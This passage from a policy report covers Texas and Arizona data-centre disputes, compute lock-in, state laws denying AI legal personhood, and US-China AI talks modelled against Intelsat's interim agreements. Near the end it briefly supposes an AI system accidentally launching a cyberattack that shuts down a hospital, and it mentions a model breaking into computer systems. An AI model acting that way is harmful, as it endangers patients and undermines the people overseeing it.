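The order left large gaps. It did not clearly cover the roughly 50 counties outside the main grid, or sites that generate all their own power. The grid operator, ERCOT, planned to question only projects above 25 megawatts. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) described the order to clients as "not a moratorium on data center development". ERCOT suspended its connection studies but did not at first move the April 2027 deadline for their results, so some projects might have lost no time.

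On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. Within days the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres, according to a report by two advocacy groups, cited by Kern. Abbott's spokesman said the agency had approved no permits. On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa. Ten days later his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and the agency resumed normal reviews without waiting for the findings, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The first permit after that apparently went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre.

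The pause, then, did little to slow construction but was more useful for gathering information. Some data centres had ignored an earlier state survey of water and power use, although the law required them to answer. Once projects could be refused a grid connection for not answering, 95% of those in the audit responded to a survey of more than 250 questions, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The legal duty to disclose had achieved much less without the power to refuse a connection. The public will see less than regulators do, because by 3 December only six of more than 400 projects were open to publishing their own answers, and ERCOT planned to release the rest only as totals.

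Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes protections. She can probably extend the pause herself, but ending tax breaks will require the state Senate, which Republicans still control (Texas Public Radio, *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers*, 2026). A deal looks possible, since Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that a majority of senators have already signed on to a bill on cooling, water reporting and tax relief. Hinojosa has also said she doubts that she can stop projects the state has already approved, which gives developers a reason to get approval quickly.

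### What happened when Tucson refused

The developer Beale Infrastructure is building a data centre called Project Blue just outside Tucson, Arizona. Beale wanted the city to annex the site and supply it with water. In August 2025, after an outcry over the project's water and electricity use, the city council unanimously rejected the proposal.

Beale continued the project under the jurisdiction of Pima County, which sold it the land that December. Without city water, Beale agreed to cool the building with air and a closed loop of recirculated water. By April 2026 contractors were clearing the site, and KGUN's *Land prep begins for Project Blue construction* reports that Beale expects to open the data centre in 2028.

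The refusal changed the design of the data centre more than its location. The council saved water partly by giving up its say over the rest of the project. Beale now expects to use 17 to 22 acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres), although its permits allow 96.5. But the Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site* notes that this will be groundwater, whereas the city would eventually have supplied treated wastewater. Air cooling also often uses more electricity, according to ABC15's *Two Southern Arizona data centers move forward*.

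Soon after the land sale, the nearby town of Marana rezoned about 600 acres for another Beale data centre. "Marana cannot be the community that ignores opportunities," its mayor said. His reasoning makes sense for a single town. If a data centre is coming to the area anyway, a town that refuses it still shares the strain on the regional grid but gets none of the tax revenue. Each town may therefore accept a project that the towns would have rejected if they had decided together. Only a government that covers the whole area can prevent this, which helps explain why opponents took their campaign to the states.

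### From zoning meetings to the midterms

The most widely quoted figures on this campaign come from Data Center Watch, a tracker from the AI security company 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) puts the total for all of 2025 at $156 billion.

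The tracker's totals combine blocked projects with delayed ones. In its first report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, only $18 billion was blocked. The public summary for early 2026 doesn't give the split, and the company sells the project-level data that would show it. If the blocked share was the same as in the first report, opponents blocked about $37 billion of projects and delayed the other $93 billion. The count might also include projects that ran out of money while neighbours were protesting. The trend is more believable than the totals because other evidence supports it.

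In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure giving voters a veto over large local tax subsidies, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). Voters chose tighter control in 46 of the 47 local measures decided by 4 November, according to a count by the election site Ballotpedia cited in Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026). The count exaggerates how one-sided national opinion is, because such measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. But in an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

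Local opposition to data centres changed Abbott's policy. A year before the election he was calling Texas the epicentre of AI development, but by July he was talking about pushing back, and in August he ordered the audit. The evidence that data centres caused his defeat is weaker, because Democrats did well almost everywhere that night and both candidates were promising to restrain the industry.

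### Do local limits slow AI or move it?

While developers have more candidate sites than they need, local limits plausibly only move data centres and have little effect on the pace of AI. Suppose a developer has four possible sites, each with a 30% chance of refusal. If the four decisions are independent, the chance of losing every site is below 1%. If the sites are all subject to a single statewide moratorium that has a 30% chance of passing, the chance of losing them all is 30%. Scattered refusals therefore mostly move projects, but a refusal by a large state can slow projects down.

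Texas has about 25% of planned American data centre capacity, and all the states likely to impose restrictions have about 45%, according to Goldman Sachs estimates reported by Freedom Bunker. If a nine-month pause had stopped every Texan project that would have opened in a given year, and none had moved to other states, new capacity nationwide would have been about 19% lower that year. If half had moved, it would have been about 9% lower. The actual pause had a much smaller effect because construction already under way continued.

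A developer short of computing power can also serve fewer customers so that it can keep training its next model. A shortage of sites would therefore probably slow the spread of AI products before it slowed the development of the most advanced models. If a developer lacks chips, another site would not help it.

On balance, the record so far suggests that local limits move AI, though often from one kind of project to another. The August order may not have applied to sites that make all their own power, and a Chevron executive says officials in Austin have made clear that data centres must bring their own. Chevron plans a 2.67-gigawatt gas plant in Reeves County that would supply Microsoft for 20 years without using the grid. Kern reports announced plans for about 38 gigawatts of such gas plants in Texas, though several of the largest projects have no customers yet. Local limits would affect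 the overall pace of AI more if many states adopted them at once, which is less unlikely since the midterms. According to MultiState, Maine's legislature has already passed a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

### Chips for five years, power lines for fifty

The parts of a data centre wear out at very different rates. These are rough figures:

| Asset | Typical working life |
|---|---|
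| AI chips | 4–6 years |
| Building | 20–40 years |
| Gas-fired power plant | 30–40 years |
| High-voltage transmission line | 50 years or more |

A county's decision to approve a data centre still matters after the first chips are replaced. Chips are the most expensive and shortest-lived part of a data centre, but owners will usually put new ones in the same building because it already has power. As chips become more efficient, the site can do more computation with the electricity the county approved. A site with a 20-year electricity contract could hold four generations of chips. If the computation per unit of electricity doubled every two and a half years, the fourth generation, installed in year 15, would do 64 times as much as the first with the same electricity.

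Climate researchers have studied the same problem under the name "carbon lock-in". Gregory Unruh introduced the term in 2000 to describe how fossil-fuel technology and the institutions around it support each other through increasing returns. The physical part of the mechanism comes from construction costs. Suppose electricity from a planned gas plant would cost $60 per megawatt-hour, half of it for construction, while a cleaner source would cost $50. The cleaner source is cheaper until someone builds the gas plant. After that, running the plant costs only $30 per megawatt-hour, which is $20 less than the cleaner source.

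Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews measured the result in 2010. For each existing plant or vehicle they multiplied yearly emissions e by the years it had left, its expected life L minus its age a, and added these up:

committed emissions = Σ e × (L − a)

They estimated about 496 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and concluded that the most threatening sources had yet to be built. By 2019, Dan Tong and colleagues put the figure at 658 billion tonnes, more than the world could then emit with an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. By the same method, Chevron's plant would emit about 150 million tonnes over its 20-year contract if it ran at 80% of capacity and emitted 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Chevron had not made its final investment decision by late November, so these emissions were still easy to avoid.

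The comparison with carbon has limits. A data centre can switch to cleaner power or run different software, and its harm or benefit depends on what people compute there. But the site persists, along with its power supply and the local interests that grow up around it. In Abilene, where the developers of the Stargate project have finished at least six of eight buildings, sales tax revenue through May was 34% higher than in the same period a year earlier. Officials say the new revenue helps pay for roads and schools. Rents have also risen by nearly half in a year, so some residents now have reasons to resent the project, while others depend on it.

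### Whose territory

State laws on frontier AI mostly regulate the developer rather than the data centre, so a company cannot escape California's SB 53 just by putting its chips in Texas. But the government where a data centre is located can send inspectors or cut the power without another government's help. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a CNN report that a quarter of the planned American build-out is due to happen in Texas. Texas could therefore end up with more of this physical control than any other state, while having little say over how companies train their models. Federal officials would also have access to these sites.

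If local refusals pushed the largest clusters abroad, the US government would have to rely on chip licences and the host country's goodwill. Nothing in the Texas or Tucson cases points to such a move, and a shift to remote parts of the United States looks more likely. SpaceX has proposed one of the country's largest data centres near a dry lake in rural Arizona (Migoya 2026, *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona*), though there is no evidence that the company moved the project from Texas. Reeves County, in Texas, has about 4,000 households spread over 2,600 square miles. A county government this small will find it hard to bargain with a company that can spend more on one building than the county spends in decades.

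The Texas audit may help inspectors check an international limit on computing power, though it wasn't designed for that. It covers who owns and controls each site and how much power the site will draw, and ERCOT has the coordinates. Inspectors would need almost exactly this information. But sites that generate all their own power may fall outside the audit, so if more developers follow Chevron and Microsoft in going off the grid, some of the largest clusters in Texas could be missing from it.

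## State laws that deny AI systems legal personhood

Four states have passed short laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, though the question may stay theoretical for decades. A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties under the law, for example by owning property, signing contracts or being sued. Humans and corporations are legal persons. No American court has treated an AI system as one.

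### Two bans and two definitions

Since 2022, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to deny AI systems legal personhood. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) counts four enacted bans, while *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) counts two. Liebman was writing just before Tennessee's bill became law, and he leaves out North Dakota's law because it only defines the word "person". Tennessee's law does the same, so only two of the four laws are bans.

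| State | Measure | What it does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | HB 720 | Bars personhood for AI | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | HB 1361 | Leaves AI out of the definition of "person" | Law since April 2023 |
| Utah | HB 249 | Bars personhood for AI | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | SB 837 | Leaves AI out of the definition of "person" | Law since April 2026 |
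| Ohio | HB 469 | Bars personhood, declares AI nonsentient, makes humans liable | In a House committee |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | Bars personhood | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate |
| Missouri | HB 1462 | Similar to Ohio's bill | Not enacted |
| Wisconsin | AB 959 | Bars all rights and duties, declares AI not conscious | Not enacted |
| South Carolina, Washington | Bills copied from Utah's | Bar personhood | Not enacted |

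Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action after 21 April. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said in High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) that he would look for ways to bring back some of his AI proposals. Ohio's legislature can still act until the end of December. The other states with unpassed bills have finished their sessions, so sponsors there would have to reintroduce them in 2027.

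Idaho's statute, which Counsel Stack's *Personhood Status* (2026) reproduces, provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". Under the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI. The term covers courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature. But one legislature cannot bind the next, and a later Utah law giving AI systems some rights would prevail, so in practice the ban constrains courts, agencies and local governments.

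Utah's ban covers both human-style and corporate-style personhood, because the legislature defined legal personhood as the "legal rights and obligations" of either an individual or another kind of person. The ban may still allow specific protections. It also covers animals, and Utah still punishes cruelty to them. During the debate, one senator suggested that the state could give the Great Salt Lake substantive rights without calling it a person. The same could be true of an AI system.

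The two definitions are weaker. In the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, the term "person" "does not include" AI. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) describes a similar definition in Tennessee that also excludes algorithms, software and machines. If a law in either state lets "a person" file a lawsuit, an AI system cannot use it. But neither prohibits officials from recognising AI rights on another legal basis. The North Dakota bill's sponsors had proposed an outright ban, but their colleagues replaced it with the definition.

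### Personhood, consciousness and liability

All four enacted laws deal only with legal status. Ohio's HB 469 would also declare that AI systems cannot be conscious and make humans liable for the harm these systems cause. Legal status and consciousness are separable, because a corporation is a legal person but feels nothing, and a dog can feel pain without being a legal person.

The Ohio bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and bar anyone from considering them to have "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". Even if scientists convinced an Ohio judge that some future system was suffering, the judge would have to rule as if it were not. Hardly any Ohio law depends on consciousness today, so this part of the bill would have little immediate effect. It would matter more if legislators later passed a law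 protecting "sentient beings" in general, because AI systems would be excluded.

The liability provisions could matter immediately. The owner or user who directed an AI system would be responsible for harm it caused, and developers would be liable for defective designs. AI systems could not own property or serve as company directors, and any attempt to hold one liable would be void. In unusual cases, these rules could leave victims without compensation. If an anonymous developer released an AI agent that earned cryptocurrency and then defrauded someone, the bill would assign the agent's assets to a developer whom nobody could find, and the court could not order the agent to pay.

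The Ohio Legislature's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* page showed on 22 November that the committee had not reported the bill.

### What the sponsors wanted

AI was a minor concern in the first of these laws. Tammy Nichols, the Republican who sponsored Idaho's law, told senators that the agriculture industry had brought her the issue because it worried about legal rights for farm animals. When a House committee asked her for examples of harm, she mentioned an orangutan that had come to Florida after another country granted it personhood, and a planned Texas brothel whose robots were to get workers' rights. Liebman considers such stories apocryphal. In Utah, the main dispute was over rivers and the Great Salt Lake, and most of the public opposition came from supporters of rights for the lake.

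Since 2025 the bills have focused more on AI, and sponsors most often say they want to keep humans accountable. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Maynard has said AI should have no more rights than a hammer and that companies should not be able to blame it for accidents. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) reports that Ohio's sponsor, Republican Thaddeus Claggett, wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". He also wants to ban marriage to an AI system, partly because a spouse can make medical and financial decisions.

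Claggett also appeals to the religious doctrine of *imago dei*, that God made humans alone in his image, and concludes that AI will "forever and always be non-sentient". Maynard made a related argument in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), tracing human rights to the Creator. People who accept this reasoning would see no point in a review clause, since no experiment could change the answer.

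Child safety is a weaker reason for these bills, because a chatbot's legal status isn't why a lonely teenager becomes attached to it. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cited deaths linked to AI companions alongside attempts to run chatbots for public office. To protect children, *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a survey of these bills, suggests restricting their access to chatbots instead.

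### The case for a ban

*Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) makes the best argument about liability, although it rejects the sponsors' theory of personhood. Corporations protect their owners from most lawsuits. If an AI system were a separate person, its developer might get the same protection, and anyone the system harmed would have to sue a machine with little money.

For example, suppose a delivery company's robots have a 5% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $20 million. The expected loss is $1 million a year. Safety equipment that costs $300,000 a year and halves the risk saves $500,000 a year in expected losses, so a company that pays for its accidents will buy it. Now suppose the AI system itself is liable and the company has given it $1 million. The company can lose only that $1 million, so the equipment saves it $25,000 a year and isn't worth buying.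 After an accident, the victims recover $1 million of the $20 million they lost.

A state could require AI persons to carry insurance, but Kalantry points out that nobody yet knows how much harm AI persons could do, so the insurance might not cover it. Courts can also make a company's owners pay when the owners have used the company to commit fraud, but courts seldom do this.

Another danger is that software is easy to copy. About 5.8 million people voted in Ohio in the 2024 presidential election. If AI systems could vote, a company with enough computers to run six million copies of one could outvote all of them. AI persons that owned property and companies might also accumulate wealth and political influence at the expense of humans, although AI Frontiers notes that a sufficiently powerful system might do this without legal status.

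Bans are also easier to undo than a grant of rights, an advantage their sponsors rarely mention. A legislature can repeal a ban in one session. Taking rights away from AI systems that already owned property and employed people would be much harder, because everyone who had done business with them would have a reason to object. So if a state had to choose now between banning AI personhood and granting it, the ban would be the more cautious choice.

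### The case against closing the question now

States don't have to decide whether to grant or deny AI systems legal personhood, because AI systems have none under existing law. A ban mainly stops judges from granting it, which they seem unlikely to do. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of American court decisions that found little support among judges for extending corporate-style personhood. Courts have also consistently refused to treat animals as persons, often on the grounds that legislatures should decide. A ban therefore protects against an unlikely danger, though it does little harm today.

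Denying AI systems legal personhood is also a poor way to keep companies accountable. Kalantry describes a California law that prevents defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The law removes the excuse that worries Maynard and Claggett without addressing personhood. A state worried about AI systems voting or marrying could similarly ban only those things, as AI Frontiers recommends.

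Some critics think limited personhood could make advanced AI safer. AI Frontiers cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that AI systems able to own property and make contracts would have something to lose by breaking the law. A court could fine them or cut off their computing power. These penalties would work only if a system's goals made it respond to them, which nobody has shown. That uncertainty is a reason to run experiments before legislating in either direction. Researchers could start with an ordinary company that AI agents manage, since the enacted laws don't address whether a non-person can manage one.

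The strongest objection to these laws is to their declarations about consciousness. Some scientists and philosophers hold that the right kind of computation would be conscious in any material, a view called computational functionalism. Others think that consciousness requires biology. In a survey cited by The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 582 AI researchers gave a median probability of 25 to 30% that AI systems will have some inner experience within a decade. AI researchers aren't necessarily experts in consciousness, so these numbers are weak evidence. But a legislature has even less basis for declaring that no AI system will ever be conscious, and it can hold humans liable without doing so.

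### How a state's definition could spread

Legislators in several states have already copied this idea from one another. North Dakota's legislature started with wording very close to Idaho's. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri use the same list of 11 prohibited categories as Utah, which includes AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. Washington's bill followed a local vote in Everett that gave rights to the Snohomish River. The bill's sponsor called it a response to an "anti-development agenda", so a local dispute over river rights could have settled AI's legal status across the state.

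Organised opposition has been rare, but businesses have objected to the broader bills. TechNet, a trade group that includes leading AI companies, opposes Ohio's liability provisions and its definition of AI, which could cover spellcheckers and satellite navigation. *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* reports that the Missouri Chamber of Commerce told legislators a bill there would deter investment. The four laws that passed contain no liability rules, so legislators may find it easiest to pass provisions that affect nobody yet, although Oklahoma's narrow bill also stalled.

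A ban in one state can also reduce the value of personhood granted in another. If Nevada let AI systems register as legal persons, one might sue a customer in Utah over an unpaid bill. Under Utah's law, the judge could not recognise the plaintiff as a legal person. The AI system could perhaps get around this by winning its case in Nevada first, because the US Constitution generally requires states to enforce each other's court judgments. But it would still be a less attractive business partner than an ordinary company, and every additional state with a ban would make Nevada personhood less useful.

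Federal courts could apply a state's ban too. To decide whether a party that is neither an individual nor a corporation can sue, they usually apply the law of the state where the court is located. Idaho placed its ban in a chapter on the parties to lawsuits, so a federal judge in Boise would probably have to consider it. Congress could also write a similar definition into federal law. Judges in states without a ban could cite the existing statutes as evidence of what legislatures want, but they should give that evidence little weight, since Utah's Senate passed its law without floor debate.

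### What could undo one

A legislature can repeal any of the four laws with an ordinary majority and the governor's signature. Congress could override them where it has the power to legislate, and state definitions don't control the meaning of federal statutes. In 2025, for example, a federal appeals court was interpreting the Copyright Act when it ruled that an AI system could not be an author. Utah's law may also face another constitutional challenge. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) called it vague and unconstitutional, but a trial judge dismissed the case that May as unsuitable for a court to decide, leaving the constitutional question open.

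Jurisdictions that grant AI systems personhood could also weaken the bans. None has done so yet, with the possible exception of Saudi Arabia, which claimed in 2017 to have made a robot called Sophia a citizen but never published documents to prove it. New Zealand has granted personhood to a river, so legislatures can extend the status to unfamiliar things. AI systems may also not need their own personhood if they can run a company that already has it. Ohio's bill would prohibit this, but the four enacted laws do not.

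The history of same-sex marriage shows how quickly strong interests can overturn a ban. From the 1990s, many states banned such marriages before any same-sex couple could marry there, and about 30 put the ban in their constitutions. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans in 2015, after couples and their families campaigned for years. AI systems can't vote and have no relatives who can, so overturning a ban on AI personhood would depend on humans who sympathised with them or stood to profit.

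### How much such a law is likely to matter

Almost nobody now has a reason to seek repeal of these laws, and Freitas-Groff's work on referendums suggests that laws can last for decades simply because people pay no attention to them. People could start paying attention again if AI systems began to earn money for themselves, or if millions of people came to believe that their AI companions could suffer. A well-funded campaign could then easily repeal a two-sentence statute from 2022.

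But the most powerful interest groups might support the bans. Developers own their models and could lose a great deal if those models gained human-style rights. The same companies might welcome corporate-style AI persons that could be sued in their place. They could therefore spend heavily to amend a ban so that it allowed this profitable kind of personhood but still excluded the kind meant to protect AI systems themselves.

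A ban is most likely to change an outcome when courts hear the first serious claims and legislators have not yet responded. Suppose there is a 30% chance that such a claim reaches a court in a state with a ban, and a 10% chance that the judge would have accepted it without the ban. The ban then has a 3% chance of deciding the case, and higher courts or a new statute could still reverse the result. These numbers are illustrative, but the direct effect is unlikely to be large while judges remain reluctant to accept such claims. The indirect effect on how other legislatures frame the question could be greater, because they have already copied the wording readily.

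### Adding a review date

None of the enacted laws or pending bills has an expiry date or a procedure for considering new science, Tony Rost writes in *The Regulatory Review*. Rost suggests a sunset clause that would end a ban after ten years unless legislators renewed it. With such a clause, Idaho's ban would expire in 2032 and Utah's in 2034. If legislators forgot to renew a ban, it would lapse, but little would go wrong at first, because AI systems would still have no personhood until a court or legislature granted it. Supporters who distrust judges would see the possibility of a court granting it as a real drawback, but they would have ten years to prepare for the renewal vote.

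At minimum, Rost proposes a review whenever a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, finds that the understanding of AI minds has materially changed. But that review might never happen, because functionalists and their opponents may never agree on what evidence would settle their dispute. A fixed review date would work better, ideally with a duty to hear from experts beforehand.

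He points to Britain's approach to animals as a model. A standing British committee advises on how policy affects animals as sentient beings. The law specifies which animals count, including vertebrates, octopuses and crabs, but ministers can add other invertebrates without a new Act. An American state could similarly keep a permanent rule that humans are liable for their AI systems, put a time limit on the personhood ban, and leave consciousness out of the statute.

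### What standing artificial minds will have

Future legislatures will have more options than treating an AI system as a citizen or a tool. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, has suggested that a sentient system might need rights like those of humans or protections like those of animals, and that corporate personhood would probably not suit it. The legal system would need a procedure for recognising a plausible candidate for rights if one appeared, as *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues while also insisting that humans have a right to protection from AI. Such a procedure could consider one type of system at a time, whereas the existing bans treat a chatbot from 2022 the same as anything people may build in the next century.

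Wrongly denying or granting rights to AI systems could do enormous harm because software is easy to copy. If some future systems can suffer, a company could create billions of them before any court had heard a case. If they cannot, giving them rights could transfer power from humans to whoever controls the copies. Legislators could not rely on the systems' own reports to learn which mistake they had made, because developers can train a system to claim or deny that it suffers. MacAskill also warns that developers might one day build minds that cannot object to their place in society. Any fair procedure would therefore need evidence about how a system works that does not depend on what the system or its owner says.

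## Temporary international agreements, from Intelsat to the talks of 2026

An end date makes a law easier to correct, and it can also make an international agreement easier to reach. In 1964 the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, which owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites. The Europeans did not want the United States to control the network for good, so the founders signed interim agreements and promised to negotiate permanent ones later.

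### Intelsat's interim years

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell this history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to build the satellite network with other countries. The government wanted a quick success in the space race and wanted to stop AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, from building a system that would mainly serve rich countries. Intelsat's members invested money and paid for the service they used. In return they got a share of the profits and free access to the technology. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop it.

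Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network, which officials estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many countries joined. But on fourteen kinds of important decisions, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European votes. For some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay a contract but could not block it if Canada, Japan and Australia sided with the United States. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

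The founders reached these terms within two years. The United States had kept the talks out of the UN, where it expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans had reason to think they would get better terms later.

The 1964 agreement, which the *Journal of Air Law and Commerce* reprinted that year, set a timetable for the new talks. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. Members were to aim for a new agreement by January 1970. The conference opened on time, in February 1969, but the old terms stayed in force until the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973.

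| | Interim agreements (1964) | Definitive agreements (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| US share of votes | About 60% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| One vote per country | No | Yes in a new assembly, but not on the board that ran the system |
| Separate regional systems | Forbidden | Possible through a set procedure |

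The United States made the main technical choice before it lost control of the organisation. AT&T had been working on medium-orbit satellites, which move across the sky, so its system would have needed many of them and expensive ground stations. Intelsat used geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler stations. It launched its first in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969. Countries built ground stations to work with Intelsat's satellites, and a Soviet rival that started in 1971 stayed small.

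The interim agreements also required the definitive agreements to keep the commitment to a single global system and protect the money members had invested. MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that the United States gave up long-term influence in exchange for speed and for control over the early decisions. It was a good trade for the Americans because the early decisions were the hardest to reverse. A temporary agreement can therefore have permanent effects through the decisions made under it.

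### What a promise to renegotiate is worth

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill uses Intelsat to support a general rule that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a period such as 20 years unless someone reauthorises them. He wants this because AGI could make commitments binding indefinitely, while nobody yet knows enough to settle questions such as what rights AI systems should have or who should own resources in space.

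MacAskill suggests that the period could also depend on how much computation the world has done since the law passed. Suppose a law ends once the world has done 20 times as much computation as it did in the year the law passed. If yearly computation doubles every year, the law ends in its fourth year. If it grows tenfold every year, the law ends in its second. The review would come sooner when AI was changing faster, but someone would have to keep a reliable count of the world's chips.

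Thomas Jefferson proposed a similar rule in 1789, when he wrote to James Madison that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". He had worked out from French mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead about 19 years later. He argued that the people who had made a law were by then no longer a majority and had no right to bind the others. Madison replied that property would lose value as the expiry date of the laws protecting it approached, and that factions would fight over whether to renew them. His objection also applies to AI, because a developer that expects a limit on training to lapse next year has a reason to stockpile chips and wait.

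A promise to renegotiate also attracts only countries that expect to have more bargaining power later, as the Europeans did in 1964. With AI, the leading country might pull further ahead, in which case its partners would do better to insist on permanent terms at the start.

Much also depends on what happens if the new talks fail. In 1948, 23 countries began to apply the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally, expecting a permanent trade organisation soon. The US Congress never approved that organisation, and the provisional rules governed much of world trade for 47 years. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had the opposite problem because it had a fixed end date and allowed only one extension. It expired in February 2026, when relations between the two countries were bad and limits were especially useful.

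Intelsat's founders avoided a sudden lapse by keeping the interim terms in force until members agreed on permanent ones. But this gives whoever benefits from the interim terms a reason to delay, and the United States did try to prolong them. Negotiators could weaken that incentive by making the interim terms slowly worse for the leading country, for example by cutting its share of the votes by two percentage points a year until a permanent agreement takes effect.

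### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. Their first high-level talks on its dangers took place in California in 2023. When officials met again in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The new Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

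In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session of a new dialogue, as Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports. Both governments then announced plans for a channel to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts. They are nearly identical, except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

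The plans have become a little more specific since then. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026). The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report.

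After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Because it is an unwritten understanding between two leaders, it may not last once either leaves office.

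A trade dispute could also halt the dialogue, because the talks are part of the two countries' trade consultations. The current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chip controls are another source of friction, and Washington tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

An incident channel would be most useful if an AI system did something that looked like a deliberate attack. In VOA's other report, *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A quick message might stop the other government from retaliating, but only if that government answers and believes the message. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister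 declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two countries already had a military hotline.

### Calls to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit the evaluators, but companies would find it harder to coordinate their pace without a government's help, because competitors that agree to hold back products may be breaking antitrust law.

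Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and he has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a November report in which he said that he and Xi both want regulations. China says it wants the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

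Britain wants to use its year as president of the G20 to negotiate an AI safety pact. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to have it ready for a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico report. One person involved said success would be a huge win for middle powers. Officials have revealed little about the pact's contents, and it would need American and Chinese approval.

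### What national law contributes

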